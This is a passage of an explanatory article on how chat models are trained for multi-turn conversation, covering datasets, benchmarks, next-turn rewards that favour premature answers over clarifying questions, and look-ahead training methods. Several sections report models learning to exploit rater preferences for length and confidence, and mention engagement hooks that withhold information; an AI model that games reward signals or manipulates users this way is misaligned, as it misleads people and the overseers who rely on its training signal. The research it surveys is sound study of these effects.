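Paying people to write long dialogues is expensive, so developers often have two language models talk to each other. These exchanges might become repetitive, so in Nemotron-Cascade 2 the simulated user can end the conversation at any point.

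Conversations are also harder to update. The Olmo 3 team replaced old replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. Replacing a reply is easy in a single-turn example, because no later message depends on it. In a conversation, the user's second message responds to the first reply and may make no sense after a different one.

Standard tests give developers little reason to make the effort. Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each of their two datasets and tested both versions on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and code. The version trained on mostly multi-turn SmolTalk averaged 51.4, and the version trained on mostly single-turn Tülu 3 averaged 50.3. These benchmarks don't measure how well a model holds a conversation, so the scores don't show how either dataset affected that ability.

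### Thirty dialogues in 2023

An early experiment suggested that a model needs very few conversations in its training data. *LIMA* (2023) reports fine-tuning a LLaMa model on 1,000 carefully chosen single-turn examples and testing it in ten live conversations. The model often referred back to earlier messages correctly, but in six of the ten conversations it failed to follow a request within three exchanges.

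The researchers then added 30 dialogues. They wrote 10 themselves and adapted 20 from comment threads on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They trained a new model on all 1,030 examples and repeated the test with the same prompts.

| | 1,000 single-turn examples | With 30 dialogues added |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent replies | 45.2% | 76.1% |
| Failed replies | 15 of 42 | 1 of 46 |

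The new model was significantly better in seven of the conversations and tied in the other three. In one conversation, the user asked where the model would travel in a time machine, then asked it to turn the answer into a fictional essay. The single-turn model repeated its answer almost word for word and added a paragraph. The new model wrote a proper story about ancient Egypt, but gave it a title about astronauts and aliens. When the user objected that the story had neither, it replied, "You're right, it doesn't," and explained what it had meant.

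The LIMA team concluded that models learn to converse during pretraining and that a few examples are enough to bring out this ability. The size of the improvement supports this conclusion, but the test used only ten short conversations, and the team graded the replies itself.

Larger amounts of single-turn data may also help. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) compared models trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models trained on Alpaca, which is about 52 times larger and mostly single-turn. The Alpaca models consistently did better on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn dialogues. So single-turn training can improve at least a second reply, although two turns are too few to show whether a model keeps a consistent tone or avoids finishing too early in a longer conversation.

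### The same request, alone and after a conversation

In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) built a test to separate conversational skill from general ability. They took requests from AlpacaEval, a single-turn benchmark, and added related exchanges before each one, making conversations of up to eight user messages. In one example, the user asks about memorable game-winning plays in sport, then asks the model to describe the winning play of a championship as a commentator. The last request makes sense by itself, whereas in the sharded test by Laban and colleagues the last message means little without the earlier ones.

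A 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the earlier assistant replies, so every model continues the same history. GPT-4.1 then compares the model's last reply with GPT-4's answer to the same request without the earlier conversation. This comparison corrects for length, so the score can be compared directly with the model's AlpacaEval score. GPT-4.1 also compares the reply with the model's own single-turn answer, and a score below 50 in this comparison means the model usually does worse after a conversation.

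| Model | Single-turn score | Score after a conversation | Self-comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 47.6 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5 | 83.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 68.0 | 68.2 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.6 | 67.7 | 48.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7 | 48.9 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.7 | 26.3 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 18.7 | 40.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1 | 52.4 | 34.0 |
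| Olmo 3 7B | 42.2 | 36.8 | 38.9 |

Some models show almost no gap between their single-turn answers and their answers after a conversation. Qwen 3 8B loses less than a point after a conversation, and it beats its own single-turn answer slightly more than half the time. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, is also close to even. Good single-turn performance can therefore carry over into these conversations, but we can't tell whether multi-turn data is the reason without seeing the models' training sets.

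The two measures often disagree. GPT-4.1 loses less than a point against GPT-4's answers but loses 58% of comparisons with itself, and Llama 3.1 8B improves on one measure and does badly on the other. Length may be part of the reason. AI judges tend to prefer longer replies, as the Olmo 3 team notes, and the self-comparison doesn't correct for length. A model that sensibly avoids repeating an earlier turn could therefore lose points for being brief.

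### Adding conversations to Olmo 3

Graf and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 7B with extra synthetic conversations. They started with a real user's request and had GPT-4.1 write other messages on the same subject, or paraphrases of the request. GPT-4.1 wrote each message independently. They then put these messages before the original request and had language models, including GPT-4.1, write the replies. For comparison, they made "self-talk" conversations, in which a model plays the user and reacts to what the assistant has written.

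They used the data for supervised fine-tuning and for preference tuning with DPO. The last two columns show results on single-turn tests of instruction following (IFEval) and knowledge (MMLU).

| Training | Single-turn score | Score after a conversation | Self-comparison | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fine-tuning | 23.9 | 10.0 | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| + 10,000 stacked | 25.1 | 24.1 | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
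| Preference tuning, no multi-turn data | 42.8 | 37.4 | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| + 10,000 stacked | 43.8 | 39.1 | 41.2 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| + 20,000 stacked and self-talk | 44.7 | 43.4 | 44.2 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

The self-comparison scores the model's replies after a conversation against its own single-turn answers. Fine-tuning on 10,000 conversations raised this score by almost 13 points but lowered the scores for instruction following and knowledge by about 5 points each. Preference tuning on 20,000 conversations raised the self-comparison from 35.0 to 44.2 and hardly changed the other two scores, though the replies after a conversation still lost more often than they won.

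The extra conversations add new requests and new replies from strong models, which could explain some of these gains even without a history. To test this, Graf and colleagues cut each conversation in a mixture of stacked and self-talk data down to a single turn and fine-tuned on the result. The self-comparison rose from 30.1 to 40.2, compared with 41.9 for the full conversations. By this measure, about 10 of the 12 points came from the additional chat data rather than its multi-turn form.

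The histories appear to help more on the other measure. Before the extra training, the score after a conversation was 13.9 points below the single-turn score. The shortened data reduced this gap to 8.6 points, and the full conversations reduced it to 4.9. Two-turn versions did at least as well as eight-turn ones on both measures. These are all single runs, though, so differences of a point or two mean little.

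In the same experiment, training on the shortened data lowered the model's scores to 73.0 on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and 59.7 on MMLU, which tests knowledge. Training on the full conversations lowered them to 72.8 and 63.2, so multi-turn form can't be the main cause of the losses. Graf and colleagues suspect the quality of the replies, which matters more in fine-tuning because the model imitates them directly.

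None of this shows that a model can learn a steady tone or sustained presence from such data. In the stacked conversations, no user message reacts to a reply, so nobody corrects the assistant, answers its question or becomes upset. The test has the same structure, and the judge scores only the quality of the last reply. A model could score well by ignoring everything before the last message, even if its tone changed abruptly. A high score mostly means earlier exchanges don't distract the model.

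The self-talk conversations contain real follow-ups, in which the simulated user changes a request or asks for clarification. Replacing some of the stacked conversations with these didn't improve the fine-tuning results (41.9 against 42.9 for the same amount of data). But the last request in the test stands alone, so the test can't measure much of what self-talk might teach.

### When multi-turn data lowered the score

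In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026; not the Liu and colleagues who tested the mediator) found that multi-turn data can make a model worse at multi-turn tasks. They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to choose the right software tools and fill in their settings, one on about 700 single-turn examples and the other on about 700 multi-turn ones. They then tested both on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of this skill.

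| Qwen3-4B | Multi-turn tasks | Single-turn, synthetic | Single-turn, from real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.7 | 88.5 | 79.3 |
| Trained on single-turn examples | 20.2 | 89.5 | 79.9 |
| Trained on multi-turn examples | 15.9 | 88.6 | 80.7 |

Multi-turn training lowered the model's score on multi-turn tasks by almost 7 points, while single-turn training lowered it by 2.5. Liu and colleagues suggest that the multi-turn examples were noisy, because a questionable choice in an early turn can spoil later turns.

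The result comes from one training run per dataset, and the two runs differed in more than the number of turns. Liu and colleagues removed single-turn examples that the model already solved every time, but did not filter the multi-turn ones. They also rewarded the single-turn model only if it wrote out its reasoning in the right format, a condition they dropped for the multi-turn model. Scores on this test also depend on the prompt. More detailed instructions in the system prompt raised the untrained model's multi-turn score from 22.9 to 37.5, a much bigger change than either kind of training produced.

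Liu and colleagues also measured how similar the training data was to the benchmark's multi-turn tasks. The multi-turn examples scored 0.063 and the single-turn examples 0.065, compared with 0.132 for the benchmark tasks' similarity to one another. A poor match could explain why neither set helped, but not why the multi-turn set did more harm. A later multi-turn set, which they selected more carefully, scored 0.082 and improved performance.

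This experiment used reinforcement learning, so the examples supplied the conversation histories and a program scored the model's own tool calls, giving each response a 1 or a 0 as soon as the model wrote it. The multi-turn data therefore added earlier turns as context, but the reward still covered only the next turn.

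## Why scoring one reply at a time favours finishing now

A reward that stops at the next reply could cause completion bias even in a model that has trained on plenty of long conversations. Two teams proposed this explanation in 2024, both as a conjecture about why chat models so rarely ask questions. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, worked on chatbots that recommend things such as films. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, worked on factual questions with more than one meaning. Their shared argument runs as follows:

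1. Raters compare replies to the latest message and don't see what happens afterwards.
2. A full answer therefore looks more helpful than a question or a pause, even when the answer rests on a guess.
3. The reward model learns to give full answers higher scores.
4. The chat model learns to write whatever scores highest.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that raters come to prefer "complete but presumptuous answers". Herlihy and colleagues add that the rater usually isn't the person who asked, and so has to guess what that person wanted.

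### What raters see and reward

Raters still commonly work this way. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use remembered information, participants read a query with two replies and chose the one they would rather receive. These judgements are noisy. When ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they favoured the same reply only 68% of the time.

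Showing that raters prefer full answers is harder, because two replies usually differ in many ways at once. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare pairs of replies on traits such as length and confidence, then checked how well each trait predicted people's choices. They used 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models. Visitors tended to choose longer, more structured and more confident replies, and to reject replies that admitted uncertainty. Raters in two other datasets, MultiPref and PRISM, favoured length even more strongly.

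Raters disagreed about replies that end with a follow-up question. The published figures imply that when only one of two replies ended this way, it won about 43% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 59% in MultiPref and 58% in PRISM. So raters don't generally dislike closing questions. But a closing question can follow a complete answer, so these figures don't show what raters think of a question asked instead of an answer.

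People may not be aware of what they reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, 2026) compared people's stated priorities with their ratings. The ratings were tied at least as closely to length, formatting and refusal language as to text measures of the qualities people said they valued. Tastes varied, and participants who asked in written comments for shorter answers gave length less weight.

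AI judges don't obviously correct for this. In MultiPref, GPT-4-Turbo favoured longer replies slightly more than the human raters did. The instructions for one AI judge in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) list "completeness and depth of explanation" among the criteria. They also mention suitable length, but not whether the reply includes necessary clarifying questions.

### How a mild preference becomes a habit

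Suppose raters choose the full answer over the question 70% of the time. Under the reward-model formula given earlier, the answer's score is then higher by $\Delta r = \ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, and training reaches the optimum, the new model $\pi$ satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(\text{answer})}{\pi(\text{question})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{answer})}{\pi_0(\text{question})}\, e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

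With $\beta = 0.2$, the last factor is about 69. A model that initially asked a question in half its replies would end up asking one in about 1 in 70, even though raters preferred the question 30% of the time. Optimisation can therefore turn a modest preference into nearly fixed behaviour, although real training usually stops short of the optimum, and a reward model can learn that questions do better after some requests than others.

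In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in trained models. They studied three ways people check that they understand each other: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and brief acknowledgements. They took recorded conversations between people, including emotional-support chats, and had models write the helper's next message at each point. Human supporters asked follow-up questions in 28% of their messages, compared with 11% for GPT-3.5.

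To find out which stage of training was responsible, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, and saved ten versions of it during each stage. Supervised fine-tuning had no measurable effect on how closely the timing of the model's checking moves matched that of the human supporters' moves. Preference tuning with DPO made the match steadily worse, with an average correlation of −0.79 between the number of training steps and how well the timing matched. In a separate set of Llama 7B models tuned on human feedback, the frequency of checking moves fell by an average of 7.0% with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and by 12.1% with DPO.

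The preference data is a likely reason. In UltraFeedback, the synthetic dataset used for Mistral, 18.35% of the rejected replies and 13.77% of the preferred ones contained a question.

The Mistral results are mixed, though. After DPO, follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0% of messages, but acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1% and clarifying questions from 0.5% to 0.9%. The evidence therefore supports a loss of follow-up questions and good timing, but not of every way of checking understanding. Shaikh and colleagues also had no comparison model trained on ratings of whole conversations, so they couldn't separate the effect of judging single replies from other effects of preference tuning.

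### When asking first is worth it

Vague requests are common. Herlihy and colleagues used a language model to classify 600 requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chats, and it labelled more than 23% as missing critical information. One person, for example, wanted parking near 72nd St but didn't name the city. GPT-4 mostly answered such requests directly. Whether that was a mistake depends on the consequences of a wrong guess.

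Take a request with two possible readings, where the likelier one has probability $p = 0.6$. A correct answer is worth 1. Asking first costs the user $c = 0.1$ in time and effort, and repairing a wrong answer costs $r$. Over the whole conversation, the two choices are worth

$$V_{\text{ask}} = 1 - c = 0.9, \qquad V_{\text{answer}} = 1 - (1-p)\,r = 1 - 0.4r$$

Asking wins only when $(1-p)r > c$, which here means $r > 0.25$.

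| Cost of repairing a wrong answer | Value of answering first | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Suppose a next-turn reward gives the question 0.3, because it contains nothing useful yet, and the answer 0.6, because it is right 60% of the time. The model then answers regardless of $r$, which is correct in the first row but a serious mistake in the last.

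Finishing early is therefore a fault only where mistakes are hard to repair. If someone asks what "bank" means and gets the wrong sense, a few words can correct it. If a model deletes the wrong folder, $r$ may be far above 1. Whether to ask also depends on the probabilities. With $p = 0.95$, asking is better only if $r$ exceeds 2, so a model that checks every small doubt would waste people's time.

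Sometimes a model can cover both interpretations in one reply. This is better than asking a question when the burden of reading the longer reply is less than $c$. In the tests by Herlihy and colleagues, the longest replies to the vaguest requests were direct answers, which GPT-4 padded with explanations and extended lists. Clarifying replies were the shortest on average.

The calculation assumes that the user can and will answer the question and will notice a wrong answer. It also treats $r$ as fixed, although $r$ depends on how well the model can abandon a bad guess. The sharded tests suggest that models are poor at this, which makes early answers more harmful than they need to be.

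A reward for a single reply doesn't have to undervalue questions. If the grader scored both replies by their Q-values (the values in the table), the model would choose correctly. *Asking What Matters* (2026) tries something similar for software tasks. Its reward depends on whether the task description already answers the model's questions, whether they are specific to the task, whether a user could answer them, and whether the kind of information they ask for affects success. The reward scores only the questions, but its criteria reflect knowledge of later consequences.

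### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Herlihy and colleagues tested the value of asking clarifying questions in a two-step film recommendation task. A simulated user wanted a film that met up to four conditions but didn't always mention all of them. Asking a question earned nothing in the first step, since the model hadn't recommended anything. By the second step, models that had asked recommended better films than models that had answered at once, though the advantage shrank as requests became more complete. The simulated user always answered the model's questions, which real people may not do.

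Zhang and colleagues went further by changing the training signal. In their "double-turn" method, raters answer the model's clarifying question and read its next reply before saying which first reply they prefer. The researchers simulated the raters using real search questions, many of them ambiguous, and sets of accepted answers to each. For example, a question about football might mean either of two sports.

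They trained three small models to ask clarifying questions, then tuned them further in two ways. One version learned from Starling, a reward model built on 3.8 million single-turn comparisons. The other learned from whether the final answer matched what each simulated user wanted. The F1 scores, from 0 to 100, measure how much the model's answers overlap with the accepted ones.

| Model | Before preference tuning | Single-turn reward model | Double-turn labels |
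|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The double-turn labels helped every model by at least 5 points, while the single-turn reward model, Starling, helped one and barely changed the others. The result shows that judging a question in isolation is a poor way to find a good one. It doesn't show that this makes models answer instead of asking, because all the models in this table always asked a question. The comparison also favours the double-turn labels, which drew on the accepted answers to this kind of question, whereas Starling is a general-purpose reward model.

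Looking ahead didn't always help, either. A second method scored each question by how likely the model was to produce the accepted answers afterwards. With Llama 2, it did slightly worse than Starling (27.2 against 28.3).

Deciding when to ask proved harder than asking well. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to either ask or answer, with ties going to the direct answer. The Llama 2 version answered 44% of questions directly and had an F1 score of 24.3. Choosing the same share of direct answers at random gave 23.4, so the model's own choices added less than a point. The version that always asked scored 32.8, but F1 doesn't account for the user's effort. This makes $c$ zero in the calculation above, so asking is unlikely to score worse than answering directly.

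### Models that repeat a wrong answer

A model rewarded only for its first answer never practises recovering from a mistake. This can cause problems even in mathematics, where an automatic check replaces the raters.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, a third team led by a Liu, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on single answers. They told the models to try again after a wrong answer and counted "effective answers", meaning ones the model hadn't already given. The share fell for every model they tested:

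| Model size | Training algorithm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | DAPO | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| 7B | PPO | 57.6% | 51.7% |
| 1.5B | Dr. GRPO | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| 0.5B | GRPO | 34.0% | 24.3% |

They also trained their own model. When it failed a problem five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time in about 70% of cases.

Their explanation is that this training concentrates the model's probability on fewer answers. Suppose a model ignores the feedback and picks between two answers at random. If each has a probability of 0.5, two attempts match half the time. If training shifts the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, two attempts match $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time. A model could avoid repeating its answer by using the feedback, but rewarding single answers doesn't train it to do so.

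The remedy needs no new data. After a wrong answer, the training program adds a message such as "Try again" and lets the model continue, for up to five attempts in the main version. With this training, the small model Qwen2.5-3B solved 88.5% of problems on the main mathematics test within five attempts, compared with 79.7% after single-answer training. On MMLU, the figure rose from 66.8% to 85.2%.

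Part of the improvement could come from the feedback itself, because Liu and colleagues describe the baseline as making its attempts independently, without seeing which answers had failed. But the model also did better when it had only one attempt, so training must have contributed. The remedy both trains the model on histories that include its own mistakes and rewards later attempts, so the result doesn't show which change mattered more. The models trained this way had at most 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and larger ones may respond differently.

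Liu and colleagues also tried halving the reward with each further attempt, which reduced the number of attempts by about 10% without lowering the success rate. This works for mathematics problems, where the model has all the facts from the start. The same rule would discourage the model from asking for clarification on the ambiguous request above. A correct answer is worth 0.5 on the first turn and 0.25 on the second, so asking first earns 0.25, while guessing and then correcting any error earns $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.4$. A reward that counts later turns can therefore still favour finishing now if it penalises every extra turn.

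If the repetition extends beyond mathematics, single-answer training could both encourage the model to guess early and raise $r$ by making that guess harder to give up.

### From questions to presence

The same argument may explain why models offer advice too soon to people in distress, but this is an inference. The experiments above mostly concern missing information, whereas a person in distress may need time or attention more than a better-informed answer.

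One OpenAssistant user wrote that a friend barely talked to them anymore and that they didn't know why. A model could reply with five possible reasons and a draft message to the friend, or it could say that this sounds confusing and painful and ask when things changed. The second reply looks unfinished on its own. Its value might appear three messages later, when the person mentions a quarrel they were too ashamed to bring up at first, but a rater who sees only one reply wouldn't see that.

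Existing ratings only partly support this. Findeis and colleagues found that raters in MultiPref and PRISM favoured both longer replies and more empathetic ones. A reply can satisfy both preferences by following a sentence of sympathy with a full list of suggestions, which resembles what the models did in the simulated dementia conversations. The Mistral experiment is also consistent with this, since acknowledgements became more common and follow-up questions rarer after preference tuning. Next-turn scoring may therefore discourage models from stopping after they express sympathy, without discouraging warmth itself.

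Researchers could test the inference by collecting pairs of replies to people in distress, where one reply gives advice immediately and the other attends to the person without solving anything. They would randomly assign raters to read either the replies alone or the replies with the conversations that followed. If the inference is right, raters who see the whole conversation should choose the attentive reply more often. The researchers could then train one copy of a model on each set of ratings and compare how soon each copy gives unrequested advice. The test would have to include people who wanted advice straight away, or it would reward holding back in every case. If both groups of raters chose alike, early advice would probably have another cause, perhaps the training examples or the raters' own tastes.

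### Why chatbots still end with offers and questions

Many chatbots now end their replies by asking whether the user would like a table, a shorter version or a next step. This looks like evidence that training rewards questions after all. Some people find these questions annoying. In *Feedback on Forced Follow-Up Prompts in ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user compares them to "scaffolding left up after the structure is built".

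The habit varies a lot between models. Findeis and colleagues measured how much more often various models ended with a follow-up question than GPT-4o did, on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-5-Chat scored +0.46, but its successor GPT-5.1-Chat scored +0.07. Claude Opus 4.7 scored +0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Pro −0.10. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) found soft follow-up offers in just 4.31% of GPT-5.4's answers to shopping prompts, though its search used a limited list of phrases and could have missed offers worded differently.

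Closing questions fit the argument because they follow the answer instead of replacing it. In the earlier example, answering scored 0.6 and asking a question instead scored 0.3. If a grader adds 0.02 for an ending that seems attentive, an answer that ends with a stock offer scores 0.62, more than either. Raters in MultiPref and PRISM tended to choose replies with closing questions, so a reward model trained on such data could easily learn to favour them. However, Chatbot Arena's visitors tended to choose replies without them, and developers may also add these endings on purpose, so the cause in any particular model is uncertain.

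A formulaic follow-up doesn't make a reply patient, because the model has already committed to a guess about what the person wants. If the request was ambiguous, the model has answered the likelier reading, and offering to put the answer in a table doesn't help if that reading was wrong. In a conversation about grief, offering to draft a schedule may even steer the person away from what they were saying.

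Deliberately withholding information that the model could give at once isn't patience either. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behaviour in chatbots, counts this as an engagement hook, along with personal-sounding closers after a purely factual question. A good clarifying question, by contrast, is meant to get information the model needs for its answer.

The number of questions a model asks is therefore a poor measure of its patience. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to check its understanding more, its follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42% of messages, well above the human rate of 28%. The timing of these questions matched the human supporters' more closely than before, but still less closely than people matched one another. The few clarifying questions it added matched human timing slightly less well than chance.

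The messages after the question are more informative. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) uses public chat logs to compare questions that express curiosity with the model's other questions, and checks whether the user's next message explains more or asks something in return. Researchers could compare closing questions in a similar way, and also check whether the model's next reply uses what the user said. A longer message from the user wouldn't be enough on its own, since people also write more when correcting a misunderstanding.

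## Rewards that count the rest of the conversation

Researchers in reinforcement learning have long scored moves in games by how the game turns out, since giving up a piece can lead to a win many moves later. Since 2024, several teams have adapted this approach to chat models. They use similar measures of how the conversation turns out but estimate them in different ways.

### Dialogue as a series of decisions

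At turn $k$, the state $s_k$ is the transcript up to the user's latest message. The model gives a reply $y_k$, the user responds, and the longer transcript becomes the next state. When the conversation ends, the whole trajectory $\tau$ gets one conversation-level reward, $R(\tau)$. If $\pi$ is the model's current way of choosing replies (its policy), the Q-value of a reply is

$$Q^{\pi}(s_k, y_k) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R(\tau) \mid s_k, y_k\big]$$

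As before, this is the average final score if the model gives this reply and then carries on as usual.

Averaging the Q-values of all the replies the model might give produces $V^{\pi}(s_k)$, the expected final score before the model has replied. The difference between the two is the reply's advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s_k, y_k) = Q^{\pi}(s_k, y_k) - V^{\pi}(s_k)$$

The person who wanted parking near 72nd St didn't name the city. If such conversations usually end with a score of 0.5, but average 0.8 when the model asks which city, then asking has an advantage of 0.3. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely.

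The transcript leaves out the user's goal, which is important. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds this goal to the state as something the model cannot see. Two people can send the same message and want different things, so the best reply is the one that does best on average across their goals.

Nobody can compute these averages exactly, because a conversation can continue in too many ways.

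### Simulating what happens next

CollabLLM, the method of Wu and colleagues, estimates the value of a reply by trying it out:

1. The model writes a reply to the conversation so far.
2. GPT-4o-mini, playing a user with a particular goal, responds, and the conversation continues for up to $w$ more turns.
3. The program repeats step 2 from the same reply until it has three continuations.
4. It scores each resulting conversation as a whole and averages the scores.

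If $h$ is the history, $m$ the reply, $f$ a simulated continuation and $g$ the user's goal, the reward for the reply is

$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^{*}(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

$$R^{*} \approx S(\text{final answer}, y_g) - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + R_{\text{LLM}}$$

Here $S$ compares the final answer with a reference solution $y_g$. The second term penalizes length. For code and mathematics, the penalty is half a point at 1,000 tokens and stops growing at 2,000. The last term is a language model's rating of interactivity, from 0 to 1. The whole reward is a Q-value cut off after $w$ turns.

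One of their examples shows why the cut-off matters. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A provides a program at once, but the program also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user didn't ask for. Reply B asks about the user's preferences first. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers A. An immediate check of the program gives both replies zero, since A's program is wrong and B has none. Adding length and interactivity to the score puts B slightly ahead, and counting the next two or three turns gives it a large lead.

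Wu and colleagues also trained models with each kind of reward on a document-writing task. Look-ahead rewards led to better documents, shorter conversations and more interactivity than immediate rewards, and longer windows generally helped. They chose a window of $w = 2$ to limit computation, but scoring one reply can still take six simulated user messages and six further model replies.

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares the plain model, the same model prompted to be proactive, and the version trained with online DPO, which keeps simulating new conversations during training.

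| | Plain | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code passing its tests (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Mathematics answers correct (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Interactivity, documents | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Interactivity, code | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Interactivity, mathematics | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

Wu and colleagues summarise this as 18.5% better task performance and 46.3% better interactivity. Both figures are averages of relative gains, and the absolute gains in task performance are small. On 200 mathematics problems, the gain was eight more correct answers. The interactivity figure should be about 44%, because the mathematics result was compared with the plain model instead of the prompted one, which scored higher. Interactivity was also part of the training reward, so some improvement was to be expected.

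The trained model also asked for clarification more often on a task it hadn't practised, which was answering questions about short stories. It did so for 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the plain model, but also for 28% of the clear ones, compared with 10%.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. Each conversation lasted at least eight turns. Compared with the plain model, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and people finished 10.4% sooner. Participants also rated the conversation every three turns. The plain model's ratings fell between turns 6 and 9, while ratings of the other two rose. This is rare evidence from real people about how a conversation's quality changes as it gets longer. One complaint about the trained model was that it asked people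 to repeat information they had already given.

The human study doesn't isolate the effect of looking ahead, because nobody in it used a model trained on immediate rewards. That comparison exists only in simulation, where the result depends on how closely the simulated user resembles a real one.

### Comparing whole conversations

Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), by Lang and colleagues, was an early attempt to extend preference-based training from single replies to whole conversations. It needs only a judgement of which of two conversations is better, rather than the numerical score for every conversation that Wu and colleagues need. Later papers usually cite this 2024 work as Shani and colleagues.

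Preferences can be more complicated than scores. Raters might prefer a patient teacher to a lively one, a lively one to a brisk one, and a brisk one to a patient one. No set of scores can reproduce that circle. Lang and colleagues therefore look for a policy that no other policy beats on average:

$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

$P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a rater prefers a conversation by $\pi$ to one by $\pi'$. Game theorists call such a solution a Nash equilibrium. In the circle of teachers, it would be a mixture of the three styles.

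To find the equilibrium, the model is trained against itself. It generates two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model estimates which one a rater would choose. A second network learns to predict the outcome from an unfinished conversation. The Q-value of a reply is now the chance that the conversation it leads to will be preferred, minus a penalty for diverging from the starting model. The competing conversation runs from the original starting point, not from the current turn, so a reply doesn't get a high value merely for being the best option left in a conversation that has gone wrong. Lang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method converges to the equilibrium.

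In their main experiment, a small model teaches a simulated student who might, for example, prefer discussion and get anxious during lectures. Gemini Ultra, a Google model, supplied the preferences instead of people and also judged the final comparison. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won, for teachers with 770 million and 3 billion parameters.

| Training signal | Against the starting model, 770M | Against the starting model, 3B | Against single-reply training, 770M | Against single-reply training, 3B |
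|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences between single replies | 79.4 | 70.5 | – | – |
| Preferences between conversations, converted to a reward | 83.6 | 89.9 | 54.8 | 82.0 |
| Preferences between conversations, MTPO | 91.4 | 95.9 | 72.3 | 95.1 |

(The published figure for the reverse of the last comparison implies 93.1, not 95.1.)

The single-reply judge was instructed to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation, so telling a grader to think ahead was not enough. Lang and colleagues also tried a baseline in which they continued the conversation to its end from each of two replies and labelled the reply with the better ending as the winner. Training on these labels did no better than training on the ordinary judgements, winning 48.5% of comparisons, and it lost to both methods based on whole conversations.

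Their most likely explanation is that the labels went out of date. The labels were based on what followed each reply when the original model continued the conversation, but training changed the model. Zhang and colleagues' double-turn labels, described earlier, worked without being updated, perhaps because those conversations ended after one question and one answer.

Wu and colleagues object that methods like MTPO learn only which replies are correlated with good outcomes, whereas CollabLLM measures a reply's effect. This objection seems too strong when the model generates its own training conversations. The model then chooses each reply using only the transcript and some randomness, so the average outcome after a reply estimates that reply's effect. Branching from the same history mainly makes the estimate less noisy.

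Li and colleagues describe several successors that adapt DPO to whole trajectories. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) groups MTPO with REFUEL, Gao and colleagues' method, which needs no separate value network. Collecting human judgements remains difficult in practice because raters have to read two entire conversations for each one.

### Turning the problem back into single turns

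Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO*, avoid paired conversations and keep the standard tools for training single replies. They had in mind an assistant that suggests messages to a business's sales staff, where the reward is 1 if the customer does what the business wants, such as buying something, and 0 otherwise. Their method repeats four steps:

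1. Deploy the current model and record its conversations and their outcomes.
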